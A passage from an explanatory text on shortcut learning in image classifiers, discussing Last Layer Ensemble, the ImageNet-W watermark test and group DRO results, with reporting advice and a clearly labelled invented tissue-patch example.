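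Last Layer Ensemble, by Li and colleagues, alters each suspected shortcut in a separate set of training images and trains one last layer on each set, with all the layers using the same features. Another classifier estimates which kind of alteration a new image resembles, and this estimate determines how much weight each layer's prediction gets. Of the methods that did not use shortcut labels, Last Layer Ensemble lost the least accuracy on unusual backgrounds. But someone has to name every shortcut first and find a way to alter it.

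The same team looked for this effect in ImageNet, where many training photographs of cartons carry a Chinese watermark. They built a test set, ImageNet-W, by adding a similar watermark to every validation image. A standard ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% on the original images to 49.4% on ImageNet-W. Replacing textures during training reduced reliance on texture, but it also increased the watermark's boost to carton accuracy from 30 points to 36. This evidence is weaker than the UrbanCars result because ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so a six-point difference is three photographs. Most of the other increases the team found on ImageNet were also small.

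If the flip rate falls close to the control's but accuracy on conflicting images stays low, the network has stopped using colour without learning the intended feature well enough. It may be using another shortcut, or the task may be too hard for the available data.

### What a study should report

A reader needs the results of the recolouring test and its control, and the accuracy in every group, from before and after the remedy. On CelebA, for example, group DRO raised accuracy on blond men from 42.8% to 80.0% but lowered it on men with other hair colours from 99.3% to 91.2%. A single average would not show this trade-off, and whether it is worthwhile depends on how the classifier will be used.

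The report should also give the ceiling and the recovered share, the number of seeds and the spread of results across them, and every label the remedy used, including those in the validation set. It should state how many settings the researchers tried, which images they used to choose between them, and how many of those images were conflicting. Shrestha and colleagues also ask researchers to say whether the selection data had the same mix of groups as the test data.

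The following study is invented to show what such a report could look like. All its numbers are made up.

| Item | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Training data | 4,000 tissue patches from two hospitals, half with tumours; alignment rate 0.95, so 100 patches in each conflicting group |
| Remedy | Random stain colours, drawn again on each pass |
| Labels used | Diagnosis and hospital for every patch |
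| Selection rule | Highest average group accuracy on 1,000 validation patches, with 25 in each conflicting group; six colour ranges tried |
| Test data | 500 patches per group, used once |
| Seeds | Five for each kind of training |
| Ceiling | Standard training on greyscale patches with matched brightness |

| Invented result, mean of five seeds | Before | After | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pink, healthy (aligned) | 97% | 92% | 92% |
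| Purple, tumour (aligned) | 96% | 91% | 91% |
| Pink, tumour (conflicting) | 41% | 80% | 87% |
| Purple, healthy (conflicting) | 46% | 85% | 88% |
| Average group accuracy | 70.0% | 87.0% | 89.5% |
| Standard deviation of that average across seeds | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Flip rate after recolouring aligned patches | 55% | 6% | not measured |
| Flip rate after the control alteration | 4% | 4% | not measured |

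The remedy gained 17.0 points, with a standard error of 1.1, and its recovered share is 17.0/19.5 = 87%. Variation between seeds can't explain a gain of that size. The choice of colour range is less certain. With 25 patches in each conflicting validation group, the selection score has a standard error of almost three points, so two ranges of similar quality could easily rank in either order.

The flip rate is now close to that of the control, so little dependence on the colour cast remains. Accuracy is still nine points lower on conflicting patches than on aligned ones. Recolouring changes 6% of predictions on aligned patches, so the colour cast can account for at most six of those points. The rest must come from something else, such as a difference in sharpness between the hospitals or harder cases in the conflicting groups. The greyscale network also has a four-point gap. If it too uses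 a second shortcut, the true ceiling is higher than 89.5% and the recovered share is lower than 87%.

The remedy also lowered accuracy on aligned patches by five percentage points, while raising it by 39 on conflicting ones. If the hospitals kept their present mix of patients, overall accuracy would fall from 93.9% to 91.1%. It would rise only if fewer than about 89% of the patches were aligned.
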